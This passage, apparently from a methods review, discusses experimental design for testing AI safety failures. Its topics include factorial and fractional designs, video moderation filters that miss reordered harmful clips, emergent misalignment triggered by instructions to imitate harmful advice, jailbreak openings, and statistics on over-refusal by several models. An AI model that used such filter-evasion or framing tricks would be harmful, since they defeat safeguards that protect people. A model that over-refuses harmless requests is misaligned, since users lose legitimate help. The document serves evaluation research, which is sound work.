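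Kang and colleagues conclude that models are more vulnerable to moving videos than to static ones. But their static video leaves out the scenes as well as the movement, and for two of the four models the difference is less than half a point. A better static version would freeze one frame from each scene and keep the text.

They also repeated a single two-second scene to make a longer video. This succeeded less often than a video with different scenes, and they infer that variety matters more than length. But for all four models, the scene succeeded less often when it played twice than when it played once. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the rate fell from 72.4% to 55.3%. Variety can't explain this drop, because both versions show only one scene, so repetition may have an effect of its own.

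### Ordered and shuffled clips

*The Temporal Moderation Gap* (Cao, Guo et al., 2026) studied filters that screen the output of video generators. The outcome is whether a filter blocks a clip, not whether a model refuses a request. A common type of filter scores individual frames and blocks the clip if the highest score is above a threshold. If such a filter scores every frame, shuffling the frames cannot change the highest score, so the filter makes the same decision for the shuffled clip as for the original.

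People do respond to the order. The researchers had 110 people rate 61 clips that the filter had passed but an automated judge had labeled harmful, and 64 harmless clips. Each person saw the clips in only one form. The table shows how often people rated a clip above 50 on a 100-point harm scale, which counted as a decision to block it.

| Form | Harmful clips | Harmless clips |
|---|---|---|
| Video in order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
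| Eight stills | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| Single frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

Shuffling lowered the rate by 54.6 points for harmful clips and by 0.4 for harmless ones, an interaction of about 54 points. Jumpy movement is unlikely to explain the drop, because reversing the clip kept the movement smooth and lowered the rate even more. The rate for the eight stills was almost as high as for the full video, so people could recognise most of the harm without seeing continuous movement. These clips came from requests for harm that emerges over a sequence, and the filter had flagged none of the frames it sampled. Order probably matters much less in harmful videos that contain an obviously harmful frame.

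The automated judge was less sensitive to order than people were. It classified 54% of the shuffled versions of the harmful clips as harmful, while a majority of human raters did so for only 11%. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is also one of the models in *V-DEAL*. A model like this may not detect that a clip is shuffled, so an experiment on refusal needs a manipulation check, such as asking the model what happens in each version.

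Clips generated from the same prompt also vary, because the generator starts each one from a random seed. For 32% of the prompts' target concepts, changing the seed changed whether the clip was harmful and passed the filter. Each movement therefore needs clips from several seeds, just as each kind of phrasing needs several wordings, and the experimenter should not report only the seed with the most striking result.

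### Crossing motion with content

As of December 2026, no published study appears to fully cross motion with content and measure refusal. Cao and colleagues cross the form of presentation with harmful and harmless content, but they measure human ratings rather than refusal. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs 392 starting images, chosen to be harmless by themselves, with text prompts for a video generator to make something harmful happen. It has no matching prompts for a harmless movement from the same image.

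An experiment on refusal could begin with images like these. From each one, a video generator would make several clips with a harmful movement and several with a harmless one. The experimenter would then send every clip in order and shuffled, and would also send the starting image repeated to the same length. The same neutral query would come with all of them. Suppose the refusal rates were as follows (the figures are invented):

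| | Harmful movement | Harmless movement |
|---|---|---|
| In order | 40% | 15% |
| Shuffled | 20% | 15% |
| Starting image, repeated | 10% | 10% |

The two rates in the bottom row are equal because both movements begin with the same image. When the frames are in order, the model refuses clips with the harmful movement 25 points more often than clips with the harmless one. Shuffling the frames reduces this difference to 5 points, so 20 of the 25 points depend on the order of events, and the other 5 come from what individual frames show. The model also refuses the harmless clips 5 points more often than the repeated image, whether or not their frames are in order. These additional false refusals result from showing the model a changing scene, and they could come from the movement or from the extra visual detail.

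## How much do wording and context matter when the request stays the same?

Wording and context can change a model's failure rate by more than 60 percentage points, but often only in certain models or in combination with certain content. In MMJailBench, some framings worked far better than others on the same harmful requests, but the published results do not show how the effect of framing depended on other features. In a smaller experiment, the content and the wording had a strong effect together, though neither had any real effect alone.

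### Harmful advice and the instruction to imitate it

Emergent misalignment occurs when bad examples on one narrow subject make a model give bad answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers first saw it in models trained on such examples, but examples in the prompt can also cause it. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the cause is the harmful text itself or an invitation to continue it.

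In each trial, Gemini 3.1 Pro received eight short texts, mostly advice, followed by one of 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. The texts were either harmful or safe, and the prompt either presented them neutrally, as documents to consult, or told the model to imitate their style and attitude. The table shows the share of the 128 answers in each cell that a judge rated coherent but misaligned.

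| Subject | Harmful, neutral | Harmful, imitate | Safe, neutral | Safe, imitate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.0% | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Extreme sports | 1.6% | 53.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| False beliefs | 0.8% | 32.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For finance, the interaction is 66.4 points. A tester who began with safe advice in a neutral frame and changed one factor at a time would conclude that neither factor matters. The main effects are also misleading, because each is 33.2 points (the average of 0 and 66.4) even though neither factor has any measurable effect without the other.

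The safe texts were roughly 17 words long and the harmful ones 33, so length could have contributed to the difference. Liu and colleagues rewrote the safe advice on finance and sports to be within two words of the harmful advice's length, then repeated the experiment on the 35 questions furthest from the subjects of the advice. Harmful advice with the instruction to imitate it produced misaligned answers 54.3% of the time in both subjects, and no other cell exceeded 1.4%, so length does not explain the interaction.

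Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would predict this interaction, since a model that imitates bad advice will give bad advice. The more informative results are that harmful documents had almost no effect in a neutral frame and that the imitation spread to unrelated questions. Layout alone was not enough to produce the imitation either. When the same financial advice appeared as question-and-answer pairs, the rate was 37.5% if the model had to write the next answer in the series and 0% if the prompt labelled the pairs as negative examples.

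In some models, the apparent source of the harmful text also matters. Liu and colleagues placed the financial advice either in the model's own earlier replies or in the output of a software tool. The instruction to continue in the same way raised Gemini's rate of misaligned answers by 48 points when the advice was in its own replies and by 45 points when it was in tool output. For Grok 4.1, the increases were 35 points and 1 point. Grok's interaction is large but uncertain, with a 95% interval from 14 to 61 points, and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In a small screening test with the question-and-answer layout, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers.

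### Questions about cancer treatment

In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models about 15 standard treatments, such as chemotherapy, and 15 alternative ones, such as colloidal silver. Their 2 × 2 × 2 design varied the type of treatment, whether the wording was positive or negative about it, and whether they asked five questions in one conversation or separately. The positive and negative wordings differed by a few words, such as "effective" and "ineffective".

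A judge scored the five responses together. It rated them unsafe if they scored 5 or less out of 12, or if they contained a critical failure such as promotional text for an unproven therapy. The table shows the rates of unsafe responses over 1,272 sets of five questions.

| | Positive wording | Negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative treatment | 15.4% | 1.6% |
| Standard treatment | 8.7% | 13.4% |

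Positive wording raises the rate by about 14 points for alternative treatments and lowers it by about 5 for standard ones, so the interaction is about 19 points. The main effects are much smaller, about 5 points for wording and 3 for the type of treatment.

Kouzy and colleagues' main result is another form of this interaction. They found that 14.4% of conversations were unsafe when the user's view contradicted the medical evidence, compared with 5.1% when it agreed. The user contradicts the evidence by praising an alternative treatment or doubting a standard one, so the 9.3-point gap is half the interaction, as in Dasgupta and colleagues' formula.

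The paper attributes the gap to a tendency to validate what users believe. However, the request does not stay quite the same. The last of the five questions asks for promotional content about the treatment being effective or ineffective, and an advertisement for colloidal silver is a more harmful request than an article against it. Of the 111 conversations with a critical failure, 105 involved promotional content. Much of the gap could therefore come from models' willingness to write advertisements rather than from agreement with a patient's mistaken belief. When the user's view contradicted the evidence, the models were in fact better at denying that they had recommended a treatment. Scoring the other four questions separately would help settle this.

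The format of the conversation also had a large main effect. Responses were unsafe 14.7% of the time when the questions came separately and 5.2% of the time when they came in one conversation. The next table breaks down these rates by whether the user's view agreed with the evidence.

| | Separate questions | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| User agrees with the evidence | 8.2% | 2.2% |
| User contradicts the evidence | 21.2% | 8.1% |

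Asking the questions separately raises the rate of unsafe responses by 6 percentage points when the user agrees with the evidence and by 13 when the user contradicts it, an interaction of 7 points. It multiplies the odds of an unsafe response by 4.0 in the first case and 3.0 in the second, so the interaction has the opposite sign on the odds scale. Kouzy and colleagues tested the interaction on that scale and found it was not significant (P = 0.57). In percentage points, a rough calculation from their counts gives a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 13.4, although this ignores the grouping of conversations by model. Whether the user agrees with the evidence depends on both treatment and wording, so this is the design's three-factor interaction.

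Kouzy and colleagues suggest that the effect of format may not come from conversation itself, because one of the questions thanks the model for its advice and says that the user will follow it, which makes little sense when no advice came before. Their judge is another weakness. It agreed with the human classification in only 73% of 88 pilot conversations, and the human annotators had rated just two of the 88 as unsafe.

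### Which factor matters most for false refusals?

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, measured false refusals on three harmless tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and rating offensiveness. They tested 16 open models with nine versions of the prompt and 15 personas, such as "a Muslim person" or "a woman". Each prompt asked the model how that person would label a text.

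For each text, the researchers randomly drew ten of the 135 possible combinations of persona and prompt. This still gave about 127,000 inputs per model, in which the personas appeared nearly equally often, as did the prompts.

To compare the factors, they used a sensitivity index based on the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a yes-or-no outcome it takes a simple form. Let $p$ be the overall refusal rate and $p_x$ the rate when a factor is at level $x$. The index is then

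$$\iota = \frac{\text{average of } |p_x - p|}{2p(1-p)}.$$

The index is 0 if the refusal rate is the same at every level of a factor, and 1 if the level completely determines whether the model refuses. The overall refusal rate was about 8%, and the rates for the three tasks were 1.4%, 5.6% and 14.7%. The average difference between the task rates and the overall rate, weighted by the number of inputs, is 5 percentage points, so the index for the task is 0.050 / (2 × 0.08 × 0.92), or about 0.34. The same calculation from the published rates gives about 0.68 for the model. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues rank the model first, then the task, the persona and the prompt.

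They also fitted a logistic regression to estimate the effect of each level while holding the other factors constant. Asking a model to rate offensiveness instead of judging whether a sentence follows multiplied the odds of refusal by about 64 (a coefficient of 4.16). Naming a Black person rather than an atheist multiplied the odds by about 14, and naming a White person by about 9. Switching from the reference prompt to another prompt changed the odds by a factor of about 7 at most.

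The low ranking of the prompt is misleading because both the index and the regression average over models, and the form of the answer had large effects in different directions across several models. On the offensiveness task, Qwen1.5-32B refused 52.0% of the time when the prompt left the form of the answer open, but only 17.3% of the time over all prompts, which implies that it almost never refused when told to give only a label. Gemma2-9B shows the same pattern. Llama2-13B did the opposite, refusing 74.3% of open prompts and, by the same arithmetic, about 94% of the others.

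Part of the difference may come from how the researchers detected refusals. They counted any response that began with certain words, including "No,", as a refusal. Several prompts asked whether a given person would classify a text in a certain way, so "No," could begin a genuine answer, particularly when the prompt did not ask for only a label.

The personas also change the request from rating a text to guessing how, for example, a Black person would rate it. A model might refuse to guess because it avoids generalising about racial groups, which would fit the high refusal rates for both Black and White personas. These rates don't show that the model refuses to help Black users, since none of the prompts described the user.

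### Claims of professional authority

In an October 2026 experiment, Kucherenko and colleagues put different openings, including descriptions of the user, before the same 1,000 harmless requests, 200 from each of five sensitive categories. The table gives refusal rates in English, including those for a typical jailbreak opening that says the usual restrictions do not apply.

| Model | No opening | Defence lawyer | Supreme court counsel | Jailbreak opening |
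|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 11.1% | 13.2% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% | 15.2% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% | 14.3% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 3.1% |

Kucherenko and colleagues compared each request's label under two conditions using McNemar's test, which counts only the requests whose label changed. Both legal claims significantly raised refusals for Llama, Gemma and Apertus. In Gemma and Apertus they had a larger effect than the jailbreak opening.

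The researchers suggest that claiming more authority has a larger effect, because the supreme court claim caused more refusals on average than the lawyer claim. Their paraphrase check casts doubt on this. In the one category they rechecked, rewording the supreme court claim raised Apertus's refusals from 29 to 55 out of 200, and rewording the lawyer claim raised them by about as much. Both increases are much larger than the gap between the two claims in their original wording. The experiment supports an effect of legal claims in general, but it tested too few wordings to show which claim has the larger effect.

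Language changes the effect as well. The supreme court claim raised Apertus's refusal rate from 1.4% to 25.1% in French, but only from 1.9% to 3.5% in German. The effect also appeared when the models extracted information from real Swiss court judgments. Llama refused 18.8% of the English paragraphs without the claim and 69.0% with it, while Gemma and Qwen refused almost none either way.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that models refused 21.8% of cybersecurity requests in which users said they had authorisation, for instance as network defenders, and 11.6% of the rest. Among requests with security-sensitive keywords, the rates were 50.0% with such a claim and 28.7% without. The two groups contained different requests, so they may have differed in more than the claim of authorisation.

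### System prompts on biology requests

A system prompt can also vouch for the user, as one does in *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set keeps the same task and changes the target: an ordinary human protein (benign), a protein from a dangerous pathogen (borderline), and one from a toxin or a tightly regulated organism (dual-use).

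The researchers sent 12 of these sets to five models under different system prompts, five times each. One prompt gave the model the role of a careful senior researcher, one described the user as a credentialed biomedical researcher, and one told the model to refuse when in doubt. The table shows refusal rates over all 36 requests.

| Model | No system prompt | Neutral | Model as researcher | Vouches for user | Restrictive |
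|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.7% |

Restrictive wording had a very large effect on Nova Pro and none on Sonnet. Most of the Claude refusals came from a content filter in Anthropic's service, which may explain why the system prompt had little influence on them. The comparison is therefore between the services customers receive, not the models alone.

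Like the legal claims, vouching for the user raised Sonnet's refusals of benign requests, from 41.7% to 61.7%. The reported confidence intervals overlap (30.1–54.3% and 49.0–72.9%), although Weidener and colleagues describe them as non-overlapping. Each rate also comes from 60 responses to only 12 different requests, so the evidence is weaker than 60 independent responses would provide.

DeepSeek R1's results depend on whether answers labelled non-responsive count as refusals. One of the three judges often gave that label to long, substantive answers. When these labels were counted as refusals, R1 refused 93.3% of the time with no system prompt and 77.2% with the restrictive one, so the restrictive prompt appeared to make it less cautious. The table excludes answers labelled non-responsive, and there R1 refused more often with the restrictive prompt than with none.

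### General caution or better discrimination?

A change of wording might make a model more cautious in general, or better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. To find out which, an experimenter has to apply the change to both kinds of request, as in the blank-image experiments.

| Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rise | Mainly general caution |
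| Fall | Fall | Mainly general caution, in the other direction |
| Rise | Fall | Better discrimination |
| Fall | Rise | Worse discrimination |

When both rates rise or both fall, discrimination may have changed as well as response bias. Signal detection theory can separate the two changes, using $d'$ to measure discrimination and $c$ to measure bias.

The persona and legal experiments used only harmless requests, so the published data don't show how a claim to be a lawyer affects Llama's refusals of harmful ones. If Llama also refuses more of those, the claim has made it more cautious, but if it refuses fewer, the claim has made it worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The cancer study has the opposite gap, since it measured unsafe responses but not refusals of reasonable questions.

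Experiments that test both harmful and harmless requests mostly find that refusal rates for the two move together. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a system prompt asked models to consider the potential harm of combining pieces of information. GPT-oss-20b's share of safe responses to harmful tasks rose from 68% to 97%, and its false refusals rose from 4.7% to 11.7%. If every safe response were a refusal, $d'$ would have risen from 2.1 to 3.1 and the threshold $c$ would have fallen from 0.60 to −0.35, meaning the model became both more cautious and better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. This is a rough estimate, because a response can be safe without being a refusal and the harmless requests were not matched to the harmful ones. For GPT-5.2, the same prompt raised false refusals from 2.3% to 13.3%.

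*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) calculates $d'$ and $c$ for each condition and analyses them separately. System prompts mainly moved the threshold. The instructions to Gemini 1.5 Flash in *VLSU* had the same kind of effect, as did blank images in most of the settings Zhang and colleagues tested.

Liu and colleagues added a system message that marked the harmful advice as untrusted evidence. When models were directly instructed to imitate the advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from about 50% to zero. In a separate test, models given this kind of message still found a code hidden in the untrusted text in all 64 cases, so the message had not simply made them ignore the text. This test did not measure false refusals.

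*RefusalBench* has the right kind of design because its sets contain closely matched requests at different levels of risk. But it breaks down the system-prompt results by risk level only for the two Claude models. Both refused every borderline and dual-use request under every prompt, so no prompt could raise their refusal rate on risky requests.

For Nova Pro, the total still sets a minimum for false refusals. It refused 156 of 180 responses under the restrictive prompt, and only 120 of the 180 were to borderline or dual-use requests, so it must have refused at least 36 of the 60 benign ones (60%). Its ability to discriminate may have improved, but only with a large rise in false refusals. Mistral's 64 refusals could include all 60 responses to dual-use requests or be spread evenly over the three levels, so we can infer almost nothing about discrimination from its total.

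Weidener and colleagues measure discrimination with Youden's J, the refusal rate for dual-use requests minus the rate for benign ones. In the full benchmark, Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% and 91.5%, a J of only 0.04, while Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% and 3.0%, a J of 0.79. Kimi refused more requests of both kinds but hardly distinguished between them. (The dual-use requests have plausible research purposes, so a high J does not prove that every refusal was right.)

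J can also fall when only the model's threshold for refusing changes. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, J dropped from 0.67 to 0.23 because refusals of benign requests rose from 32.9% to 76.6%, while refusals of dual-use requests stayed at 100%. Weidener and colleagues call this a loss of discrimination, but a model that had only become stricter would show the same pattern, since its refusal rate for dual-use requests was already at the maximum.

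Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, Opus 4.7 was both stricter than Opus 4.5 and worse at telling borderline requests from benign ones. Its $d'$ was 1.05, compared with 1.84 for Opus 4.5, and the threshold fell from −0.48 to −1.25. The borderline requests are useful for this comparison because neither version refused all of them. Opus 4.5 refused 91.9% and Opus 4.7 refused 96.2%.

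## How can many factors be tested without running every combination?

An experimenter can use a fractional factorial design, which runs only a chosen subset of the combinations. A well-chosen half is enough to estimate every main effect, but each estimate combines the main effect with an interaction, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Larger interactions distort the estimates more, and interactions may be unusually large in failures of safety training.

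### What each extra factor costs

Each additional two-level factor doubles the number of cells, so four factors give 16 cells, five give 32 and ten give 1,024. The number grows faster if factors have more levels. In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) calculate that eight features with five values each have over 390,000 combinations, which would take more than 20 days to test at five seconds each.

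Running queries often takes less time than making matched images and videos or checking labels by hand, because a team can send many queries at once. Wang and colleagues collected 261,120 responses from their 16 models. Suppose a team has 200 harmful requests, each with a harmless twin, and runs every pair through 16 cells. At two minutes per response, a person would need about 107 hours to label all 3,200 responses.

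### Half of a four-factor design

Suppose the four factors are content (harmless or harmful), motion (still or video), phrasing (plain or reframed) and modality (typed or rendered). The outcome measured is whether the model refuses, since a harmless request cannot lead to unsafe compliance. The team codes the first level of each factor as −1 and the second as +1. It then lists all eight combinations of content, motion and phrasing, and in each one sets modality to the product of the other three.

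| Run | Content | Motion | Phrasing | Modality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmless (−) | still (−) | plain (−) | typed (−) |
| 2 | harmful (+) | still (−) | plain (−) | rendered (+) |
| 3 | harmless (−) | video (+) | plain (−) | rendered (+) |
| 4 | harmful (+) | video (+) | plain (−) | typed (−) |
| 5 | harmless (−) | still (−) | reframed (+) | rendered (+) |
| 6 | harmful (+) | still (−) | reframed (+) | typed (−) |
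| 7 | harmless (−) | video (+) | reframed (+) | typed (−) |
| 8 | harmful (+) | video (+) | reframed (+) | rendered (+) |

The main effect of content is the average refusal rate in the even-numbered runs minus the average in the odd-numbered runs. Each group has two stills and two videos, two plain and two reframed requests, and two typed and two rendered requests, so the main effects of the other factors cancel.

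Some interactions do not cancel. With the factors labelled A, B, C and D in the order of the table, D = ABC. Any sign multiplied by itself is +1, so the product ABCD is +1 in all eight runs. Statisticians write this as I = ABCD and call it the defining relation. Multiplying both sides by AB gives AB = CD, so the interaction between content and motion has the same sign as the interaction between phrasing and modality in every run. The two interactions are called aliased because the experiment can estimate only their sum. Likewise, AC is aliased with BD, and AD with BC. Each main effect is aliased with the interaction of the other three factors.

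In the invented experiment described earlier, phrasing and the carrier had an interaction of 24 points. Suppose their interaction has the same size for refusals here, and content and motion do not interact. The eight runs would give 24 points for the sum of the two interactions, and a team that expected the model to react to harmful movement might attribute all of it to content and motion. Adding more base requests would make the figure more precise, but the team still couldn't tell which interaction produced it.

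A design's resolution summarises how serious its aliasing is. Course notes from Purdue University define it as the length of the shortest "word" in the defining relation, not counting I. ABCD has four letters, so this design has resolution IV.

| Resolution | Main effects may be aliased with | Two-factor interactions may be aliased with | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Two-factor interactions | Main effects | 3 factors in 4 runs |
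| IV | Three-factor interactions | Other two-factor interactions | 4 factors in 8 runs |
| V | Four-factor interactions | Three-factor interactions | 5 factors in 16 runs |

Running eight cells instead of 16 halves the labelling, to about 53 hours. The team still needs the same number of stills and videos, because the eight cells include all four combinations of content and motion.

### What a fraction of the 32-cell study would have kept

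An and colleagues ran all 32 combinations of five factors: the goal in the system prompt and four manipulative phrasings (orders to obey, insults, approval that depends on compliance, and reality denial). They measured models' deference to a wrong suggestion and how often models answered correctly.

The largest effects were in GPT-5. Averaged over the other factors, reality denial multiplied its odds of deferring by about 109 and divided its odds of a correct answer by about 36. A system prompt that put the user's satisfaction first divided its odds of a correct answer by about 50. That prompt lowered accuracy and raised deference in all six models, although the increase in deference was not significant for Qwen3-Max. Orders to obey raised deference in GPT-5 and the three open Qwen3 models but lowered it in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max.

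An and colleagues could have used a half fraction with I = ABCDE, which has 16 cells and resolution V, to estimate all five main effects and all ten two-factor interactions. Their published regression contains only the main effects and the four interactions with the system prompt, all of which the half fraction could have estimated. With about 30,000 questions, it would have needed about 480,000 combinations of question and cell per model instead of 960,000.

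In exchange, each main effect would have been aliased with a four-factor interaction, and each two-factor interaction with a three-factor one. The full data could show whether those higher-order interactions are small, but the paper does not report them. The half fraction would also have left out either the cell with all five factors low or the cell with all five high, because the design is split by the product of the factor signs, which is −1 for the first cell and +1 for the second.

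Untested combinations can matter. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used a 16-run design of this kind to test five changes to small language models, training each version twice. The version with all five changes performed best. One change, an attention gate, had almost no effect on average, but the experiment could not show whether removing it would improve the best version, because the version with only the other four changes was not among the 16. Training each version twice showed how much the results varied between runs but did not reduce the aliasing.

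A quarter fraction with eight runs would have been much riskier for An and colleagues. With five factors in eight runs, some main effects have to be aliased with two-factor interactions. Suppose they had set reality denial to the product of the system prompt and orders to obey. For deference in Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full design gives coefficients of +0.10 for reality denial and −0.38 for that interaction. The quarter fraction would estimate their sum, −0.28, and suggest that reality denial multiplies the odds of deferring by 0.58. If they had reversed the sign of the product, which is an equally valid design, they would have estimated 0.10 + 0.38 = 0.48, which multiplies the odds by 2.6. The full design gives a factor of 1.2, which is not statistically significant. (These calculations assume that the interactions missing from the published regression are zero.)

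### Screening many features at once

Early in a project, a team may have ten or more suspect features and want to find the few that matter. Plackett-Burman designs, introduced in 1946, can estimate the main effects of up to 11 two-level factors in 12 runs. The first run has the signs + + − + + + − − − + −. Each of the next ten runs shifts the previous run's signs one place to the right, moving the last sign to the front, and the final run is all minuses. According to *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions* (2017), designs of this type exist when the number of runs is a multiple of four, and they can include one fewer factor than the number of runs.

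Interactions still bias the estimates, but the bias from each interaction is spread over many of them. *MOODE* (2024), which describes software for designing experiments, states that in the 12-run design every two-factor interaction biases the estimated main effects of all the factors not involved in it, with a weight of one third. A 24-point interaction between phrasing and modality would therefore shift the estimated main effect of each of the other nine factors by 4 points, up or down. A resolution III design that aliased the same interaction with a single main effect would shift that one estimate by 12 points.

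The 12-run design works best when only a few factors matter. *Recent Developments in Nonregular Fractional Factorial Designs* (2008) notes that the 12 runs include all eight combinations of settings for any three factors. If three of the 11 features stand out, the team can use the same runs to look for interactions among them.

*TCARD* (2026) screens 15 optional prompt instructions, such as setting a role or asking the model to check its answer, for their effect on how well Llama 3.1 8B solves mathematics problems. Each prompt contains exactly three of the instructions, and the design uses 21 of the 455 possible prompts. Because the number of added instructions is always the same, it cannot confound the comparison. A team could screen the individual sentences of a jailbreak framing in the same way.

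### Separating aliased effects with more runs

If a fraction gives an ambiguous result, the team can add runs to resolve it. ReliaSoft's *Experiment Design and Analysis Reference* describes folding over, which means repeating the design with the signs reversed. For three factors in four runs with C = AB, the first set of runs estimates A + BC and the second estimates A − BC. The average of the two is A, and half their difference is BC.

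Reversing every sign in the four-factor design above would only repeat the same eight cells, because run 1 becomes run 8, run 2 becomes run 7 and so on. Reversing only the modality column gives the eight missing cells and completes the full factorial.

Two extra cells may be enough if only one ambiguity matters. Runs 1 and 4 both use plain, typed requests, one harmless with a still and the other harmful with a video. The team can complete a 2 × 2 experiment on content and motion by adding a harmful request with a still and a harmless request with a video, both also plain and typed. If content and motion don't interact, the 24 points probably come from the interaction between phrasing and modality. This assumes that three-factor interactions are small, and the estimate is noisier because it uses only four cells. The team should also repeat a few of the original cells, in case the provider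 has changed the model since the first batch.

### Reusing expensive videos

Split-plot designs suit experiments in which some factors are harder to change than others. They come from agriculture, where irrigation has to cover a large area but a farmer can easily plant different seed varieties within it. Researchers assigned irrigation to whole plots, then divided each plot among the varieties.

In an experiment on refusal, the video can be the whole plot. The team makes a limited number of videos and sends each one with several versions of the text, such as plain and reframed requests. This is cheap, but the responses to one video are not independent evidence about motion, because an unusual video can affect all of them. If the still and moving conditions each have $m$ clips and the team collects $r$ responses per clip, the variance of the estimated effect of motion is

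$$2\left(\frac{\sigma_c^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{mr}\right),$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation between clips and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation between responses to the same clip. More responses per clip reduce only the second term. The table gives the standard error if $\sigma_c$ is 20 percentage points and $\sigma_r$ is 40 (both figures are invented).

| Clips per condition | Responses per clip | Total responses | Standard error for motion |
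|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 320 | 6.3 points |
| 40 | 40 | 3,200 | 4.7 points |
| 80 | 4 | 640 | 4.5 points |

Doubling the number of clips helps slightly more than collecting ten times as many responses to the same clips. Treating all 320 responses in the first row as independent would give a standard error of 5.0 points, which is too small. The effect of phrasing is easier to estimate because each clip appears with both plain and reframed requests, so differences between clips cancel out. If phrasing has the same effect for every clip, the standard error is only 4.5 points.

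### Are most interactions small?

Fractional designs rely on three regularities. Effect sparsity means a few effects account for most of the variation. Hierarchy means main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which tend to be larger than three-factor ones. Heredity means an interaction is more likely to be important if its factors have important main effects. For a two-factor interaction, strong heredity requires both main effects to be important, while weak heredity requires only one (JMP, 2026).

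Li, Sudarsanam and Frey (2006) studied these regularities in 113 data sets from published factorial experiments. They also found that when two factors both raise an outcome, their interaction usually raises it further. But the regularities are only tendencies, and the experiments did not involve language models.

An and colleagues published their coefficients for deference, which allow a partial check. The table gives the average size, ignoring sign, of the five main effects and of the four interactions with the system prompt.

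| Model | Main effects | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Hierarchy holds clearly in four of the models but not in Qwen3-Max or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Heredity also has exceptions. In Qwen3-Max, the interaction between insults and the system prompt was highly significant, although neither factor had a significant main effect. A team that screened out factors without significant main effects would have missed this interaction.

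Refusal may break these rules more severely, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests in their most familiar forms. The failures that remain after this training may need several unusual features at once, much as the misaligned answers in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* needed both harmful advice and an instruction to imitate it.

Suppose that a model complies with 80% of harmful requests when four features are all present, and with none otherwise. For each of the 15 effects, from the main effects to the four-factor interaction, the average of the cells with a plus sign then differs from the average of the others by 10 percentage points, so there is no sparsity or hierarchy. If the team runs a half fraction that includes the cell with all four features, all seven contrasts are 20 points in size, and the team can't tell whether the failure needs all four features or only three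 of them. If the team runs the other half, it sees no failures.

A failure can seem to need every feature even when the features do not interact in log-odds. Suppose the rate of unsafe compliance is 0.01% with none of the four features, and each feature multiplies the odds by ten. The rate is then about 0.1% with one feature, 1% with two, 9% with three and 50% with four. Sparsity is more plausible on the log-odds scale, but rates near zero are hard to measure unless the team chooses base requests that the model sometimes answers.

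### Covering arrays

Software testers face a similar problem, but they mainly want to find failures. They use covering arrays, which include every combination of settings for any group of factors up to a chosen size. The six tests below cover every pair of settings for ten two-level factors, whereas a full factorial would need 1,024.

| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
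| 1 | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − |
| 2 | + | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| 3 | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | + | + | − |
| 4 | + | − | − | + | + | − | + | + | − | + |
| 5 | − | + | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + |
| 6 | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + |

*Covering arrays*, documentation by Dwyer and Stevens (2022), gives the general construction. Every factor is set to its low level in test 1 and its high level in three of the other five tests, with a different set of three for each factor. There are ten ways to choose three tests from five, so the design can include ten factors. Any two factors are both low in test 1 and both high in at least one other test, because two sets of three chosen from five must overlap. Since the sets differ, each factor is also high in some test where the other is low. Choi, Kim and Oh (2011) give the theorem that six tests can cover at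 most ten factors in this way.

The case for covering arrays rests on data about software faults. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) reports how many input conditions had to occur together to trigger each failure.

| Conditions needed | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
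| 2 or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 or fewer | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |

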